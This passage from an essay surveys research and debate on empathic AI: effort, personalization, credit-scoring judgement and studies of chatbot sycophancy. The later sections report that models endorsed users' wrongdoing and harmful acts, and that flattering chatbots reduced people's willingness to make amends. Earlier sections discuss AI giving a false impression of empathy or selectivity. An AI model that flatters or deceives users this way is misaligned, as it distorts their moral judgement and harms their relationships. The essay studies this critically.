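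The longer studies so far provide more evidence about habits than about wellbeing. In one, run with OpenAI, people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preference for seeking support from other people fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. This could be harmless if they were taking small complaints to a chatbot and keeping the serious ones for friends. It could also be the start of a withdrawal from friends, and a month of data on preferences can't show which is happening. The result suggests that the mild preference for humans in the choice experiments may not last once people use AI regularly.

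Zhao and her colleagues had earlier found that people who interacted more with companions on Character.AI tended to have lower wellbeing, but she points out that this is a correlation, and unhappy people may seek out companions.

### Could an AI single someone out?

"In praise of empathic AI" called it an open question whether people feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them. Inzlicht and Cameron, the two authors who had studied effort most, had spent years persuading other psychologists that empathy is hard work, and Perry was now using their finding against AI. On the Behavioral Design Podcast, Inzlicht granted that people feel special when someone makes the effort to empathize with them. But he thought a machine could have the same effect, because its makers could program it to empathize with some people and not others, or it could give users the false impression that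 it was selective.

Tagesson and Stenseke propose a gentler alternative, an algorithm attuned to one person. It would treat that person as more important than any other and show more empathy as the relationship deepened. Tagesson and Stenseke accept Perry's criticism of today's generic systems but expect personalized ones to avoid it.

Personalization would probably make people feel more special, but it doesn't answer the argument about evidence. If a company gives every customer an AI that treats its owner as the most important person in the world, Ruth can learn from that treatment only that she is a customer. If an AI turned most people away, its acceptance would mean something, though perhaps only that she fitted its criteria. An AI that merely fooled her into feeling chosen would break the rule in "In praise of empathic AI" against technologies that depend on people's naivety.

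Tagesson and Stenseke also deny that empathy has to be scarce to be valuable. They cite a 2022 study by Hasson and colleagues, in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke write that the people hugged would probably not think the hugs less genuine if they knew what the huggers believed. They may well be right, but they are guessing, because the study changed the beliefs of the people giving empathy and did not measure how recipients valued it. Hugging a stranger from a group your own side distrusts also takes some nerve, even if you believe that empathy is unlimited.

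Their more general point, that attitudes to AI can change, is stronger against the AI penalty than against the argument about prediction. People may come to like AI's sympathy as much as a friend's, and the 28-day study is weak evidence that some will, but Ruth still wouldn't learn from that sympathy whom she can count on.

### What givers may lose

Shastry, Fernandes and Gray argue in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* that the loss will spread from the person who wants comfort to the giver and the relationship. Asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition, and the friend may respond with unwanted advice. AI is always available and simply sympathizes, so people will stop asking their friends. The friends will gladly let AI take over, because giving sympathy is uncomfortable and tiring. The kindness that grows out of the exchange will then disappear, unless people use AI only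 to reinforce human empathy.

This is a prediction, and the evidence covers only parts of it. The drift in preferences over 28 days fits the claim about people who seek empathy. For givers, *Go Cry to GPT* reports four studies of "empathy offloading". People who thought AI more capable of empathy were less willing to empathize with others who were suffering, and raising people's opinion of AI's empathy reduced that willingness. So the belief can cause the reluctance, at least in an experiment. None of this shows that friendships are decaying, which would take years to observe.

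This chain of effects might not hold. Friends who no longer hear every complaint about work might have more patience when someone is going through a divorce, which is roughly what anyone who stresses human fatigue should expect. A person who has calmed down with a chatbot's help may also be easier to comfort afterwards.

Ong prefers to use AI as a coach. In one study he cites, volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages, and readers often found the results more empathic than what volunteers wrote alone. Between strangers this seems a clear gain, because the person in distress mostly needs good words. It is a harder call between friends. If Tom lets an AI polish his letter, Ruth gets better sentences but has less reason to believe that he spent the evening thinking about her. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*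 reports lower ratings when people suspected AI help, though Zhao's smaller replication did not find a clear effect of this kind.

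## Where do D'Cruz and the other participants stand now?

D'Cruz also values effort, but for a different reason from Perry's. In two papers with William Kidder and the IBM researcher Kush Varshney, he argues that trying to see things from someone's point of view is a way of respecting them, and that you owe people this effort most when you are deciding whether to trust them. The three also say outright that AI has no empathy, whereas "In praise of empathic AI" sets that question aside.

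D'Cruz held this view before, during and after his work on the joint article. The first of the two papers dates from 2022 and the second from January 2024, a few weeks after the joint article appeared online.

### Forecasting and judging

*The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) starts from a letter to a *Guardian* advice column. The writer, GH, had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was in an abusive relationship and had no money of her own. She started paying off the debt as soon as she got away and learned of the default, but her low credit score still kept her from buying a home.

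A credit-scoring system uses missed payments to forecast whether someone will repay a loan. D'Cruz and colleagues say that this is a different task from judging whether that person is trustworthy, although anyone a bank turns down will take it as a verdict on their character. They compare GH, who missed payments because of abuse, with a football fan who is more likely to repay a loan when his team is winning. Missed payments and football results might both help a lender predict repayment, but abuse excuses a missed payment and a losing team doesn't. D'Cruz and colleagues argue that people recognise such excuses through empathy, so an empathic person should take part in any decision about someone's trustworthiness.

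They admit that this has a drawback, because machines often forecast better than people. A rule that uses only a defendant's age and past missed court dates is better than almost all bail judges at predicting who will flee.

The paper was presented at a symposium in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It says that existing systems couldn't reason about moral excuses. That is a fair claim about credit-scoring systems, but it is harder to defend about a chatbot that can discuss GH's excuse at length. The later paper is about language models.

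### Three ways to understand a person

Kidder, D’Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, take their definition of empathy from the philosopher Amy Coplan. It requires three things together:

- **Affective matching:** you feel, to some degree, what the other person feels.
- **Other-oriented perspective-taking:** you imagine being that person, with their history and outlook, and not yourself in their situation.
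- **Self-other differentiation:** you keep hold of your own identity and values while you do this.

This definition is stricter than the psychologists' usual division of empathy into three components, and it leaves out concern, which the authors treat as sympathy or compassion. They say language models don't meet it, because models share no feelings and predict words without imagining anyone's perspective.

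They then ask whether a model could still honour a person's "right to be an exception", a phrase they take from Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan. This is the right to have your own case considered, not just its similarity to other cases. The US Supreme Court recognised something close to it in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which required individual consideration of an offender's character and record before a death sentence.

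Kidder and colleagues distinguish three methods of working out what someone is like. Applied to GH, they would go roughly as follows:

- **Correlation:** people who have missed three payments often miss more, so she probably will too.
- **Theory:** people whose partners control the money can't pay their bills, which explains why she defaulted. This looks for a cause, but still fits her to a general rule.
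- **Empathy:** someone imagines being GH, with her fears and no money, and asks what she could have done.

A human judge can combine all three, while a language model, they claim, has only correlation.

Their own test of GPT-4 had a more favourable result than this suggests. They described a job candidate, rejected for a gap in employment, who explained that the gap came from caring for a terminally ill parent. GPT-4 listed reasons for and against reconsidering the candidate and, when asked to choose, leaned towards doing so. The authors grant that if the right is only a right to make your case and have the details count, a good enough model could honour it.

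To show that more is at stake, they imagine a lender who decides at random. The lender might happen to approve someone whose unusual circumstances justify a loan, but she was lucky, because those circumstances had nothing to do with the decision. A correct decision is therefore not enough to honour her right. They write that "accuracy, though crucial, is not a substitute for respect or for care." They also say that trying to take up someone's perspective shows respect even if the answer is no, and that refusing to try dishonours the person.

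### How well the argument holds up

The random lender example is a good argument against judging a decision by its result alone, but not against GPT-4. The candidate's reason evidently affected GPT-4's answer, which would probably have been different if he had spent the time on a beach. The authors accept that models are nothing like a random lender. So their case depends on the claims that models lack empathy and that treating someone as a possible exception requires empathy.

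Coplan's definition of empathy requires feeling, so models lack empathy by definition. It is less clear that the feeling matters to GH. Suppose a judge carefully works out what GH could have done without money, and clears her, but never shares her fear. By Coplan's definition the judge hasn't empathized, yet GH would have little to complain about, because the judge found her excuse by taking her perspective. Montemayor and his co-authors, who are at least as sceptical of empathic AI, don't require matched feelings, and *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes replacing definitions that centre on the empathizer's emotional experience.

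That makes the claim about correlation more important, and the evidence for it is old. It comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. In a typical test, someone sees a closed box with the wrong label, and the model has to predict that she will believe the label. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that the best models did about as well as seven-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then changed small details of the tests and found that a model still predicted the person would believe the label when the box was transparent or she couldn't read.

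Ullman's results show that a model of early 2023 had learned something shallower than its scores suggested. They are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A test score, good or bad, also can't settle how a model reaches its answers. Developers train models to predict text, but that doesn't determine how the models do it, and a model might get good at prediction by keeping track of who knows what. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model, as they have done for emotions. Kidder and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that correlation is the only method open to a model.

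They also say that a model can only assess people "on paper", whereas a human can be present with them. But their own example of empathy is Anna Tims, the *Guardian* columnist who answered GH, and she had only a letter, which anyone could paste into a chatbot.

The point about respect survives these objections. GH may reasonably want a person to try to understand her, even if a machine would reach the same verdict. How much that effort is worth is a separate question. In an invented example, a machine recognises 95 of every 100 people with a good excuse, and a panel of empathic humans recognises 80. Using the panel would deny loans to fifteen more of them. A tired official with forty files to finish may also make little effort to understand any of the applicants. The authors leave this trade-off open and propose asking people from different backgrounds how much accuracy they would give up.

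### Comforting someone and judging someone

D'Cruz co-wrote both "In praise of empathic AI" and a paper with Kidder and colleagues on why AI can't empathize. The two are compatible, since "In praise of empathic AI" claims only that expressions of empathy can help people. The paper with Kidder cites it for the observation that models can make people feel seen and heard.

The participants disagree more sharply about rules. Inzlicht and colleagues praise ChatGPT for not bending a rule for someone it has expressed empathy for. D'Cruz, writing with Kidder and Varshney, values empathy partly because it can reveal that a rule doesn't fit the person. Bloom had complained that empathy works like a spotlight, picking out one person and leaving others in the dark. D'Cruz and colleagues agree that this makes it a bad way to distribute disaster relief, but think you need that focus when you are judging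 one individual. They are right that a fair exception differs from favouritism. However, the same sympathy can produce either, and they admit in the 2024 paper that it can make people too ready to excuse.

Much of the apparent conflict goes away if we hold comforting and judging to different standards. If GH wants company late at night, kind words may be all she needs, and a chatbot can supply them. If she wants a loan, she needs someone to weigh her excuse properly, and kind words might only hide a failure to do so. D'Cruz and colleagues call displays of empathy a "deceptive strategy" in systems that assess people because such displays encourage unearned trust in the systems' judgement.

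In ordinary conversation, though, people often ask for both at once. A man who tells a chatbot that his sister won't speak to him wants comfort, and he probably also wants to hear that it isn't his fault. If the chatbot tells him it isn't, it has judged both him and his sister.

### Unconditional empathy

D'Cruz discussed this problem with Perry in an episode of the podcast *Sing for Science*, which they recorded at Harvard in June 2026 with the musician Sean Ono Lennon. The episode came out on August 20. Wallace reports in *Sean Ono Lennon talks human empathy, AI with Harvard fellows* that D'Cruz described chatbots' flattery as "unconditional empathy", which users get even when what they write is reprehensible. "In terms of moral development, that seems problematic," he said.

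D'Cruz has not changed his mind on this point. The joint article had already warned that unconditional empathy could distort moral judgement, and the caption to its only figure adds that users might become "self-indulgent and self-centered" without more judgemental humans to keep them in check. On the podcast he also defended trial by jury in terms close to the 2024 paper's. He speaks of the importance of appealing to someone "who also has experiences and makes the effort" to put themselves in our shoes (Bump, 2026, *UAlbany Philosophy Professor Chats AI Ethics, Empathy with Sean Ono Lennon*).

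Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of the warning in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. (Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much.) They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. "Unconditional" is therefore too strong a word, but these are poor results for an adviser.

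In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to take the user's side or not to. People whose chatbot took their side were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In two experiments with imagined quarrels, willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%.

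One of those experiments also varied the tone of the replies between warm and human-like and neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things. The harm came from the endorsement, and this matters for D'Cruz's phrase because a good friend can sympathise with you completely and still tell you to ring your sister. A chatbot could do the same in principle, although training models to be warmer has tended to make them more sycophantic.

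Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't help much either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a quarrel, under different banners. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The disclosure that Inzlicht and colleagues insist on may prevent deception about the source without reducing this harm.

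These experiments compare a flattering chatbot with a franker or a labelled one, so they can't show that people would do better without any chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a comparison with people who didn't use one. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked it over with an AI before choosing. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their leanings on average, probably because the AI also told them things they hadn't considered. The effect was no weaker for moral decisions. But dividing money in an experiment is very different from a family quarrel, where people have their pride to defend.

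Another fear in the joint article is that people used to tireless empathy will find human empathy disappointing. In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life interactions at 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral AI. This is some evidence for the disappointment, but the difference is small. They spent as much time with other people as before and were no less intellectually humble. None of these studies lasted long enough to observe moral development, which takes years and happens mostly in young people.

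### Bloom on loneliness

Bloom has become more enthusiastic and more worried. Looking back on the joint article in a 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*, he said that AI might in some ways be better company than many real people, and that this idea "did not go over especially well" in his part of academia. He also warned that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people, and that they may not like what they become if AI removes it.

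In Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he gave the example of an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, however often she repeated herself. "What could be better?" he asked. The example is moving, but as Montemayor and his co-authors pointed out, a patient with dementia may mistake simulated empathy for real empathy.

Bloom worries mainly about the young. He said people improve because others disagree with them, call them out and have their own things to talk about, and that flattering chatbots don't provide this friction. He also thinks dealing with a real person has value in itself. On reports of chatbots contributing to suicides, he asked for a comparison with human therapists and friends, as one would compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

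Bloom no longer avoids the question of whether the empathy is real. He told Nautilus that chatbots have neither empathy nor consciousness and concluded, in line with his book *Against Empathy*, that without empathy they should be less biased than people. That conclusion is hasty, because a model can pick up prejudices from its training text without feeling anything for anyone.

### Perry, Cameron and a shared book

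Perry's view of what chatbots lack has barely changed since 2023. On the podcast she called them "empty" and said that people want what lies behind the words. She is now more specific about what they can do. In a February 2026 talk reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), she said that AI can help people who need to evaluate or regulate their emotions, but not those who need someone to share an experience with them. This leaves room for AI and people to meet different needs, which the word "never" in her 2023 title seemed to rule out.

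She has also worked closely with people she once argued against. She wrote the review *AI-Generated Empathy* with Inzlicht and edited the book *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* with Cameron. Cambridge University Press scheduled the book for September 2026. Its 27 chapters include work by all four people who wrote the joint article. D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney return to the right to be an exception in a chapter called "Try to see things from my point of view", the plea that opens their 2024 paper. Bloom's chapter is called "Get real", and Perry's, written with the psychologist Jamil Zaki, is called "Humans and AIs may fulfill different empathic needs".

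Cameron and Inzlicht, writing there with Joshua Wenger and Martina Orlandi, challenge the habit of picking out a feature of human empathy, such as effort or selectivity, and concluding that human empathy is always better. They don't claim that AI empathy is better either, and would rather ask what each can offer a particular person in a particular situation.
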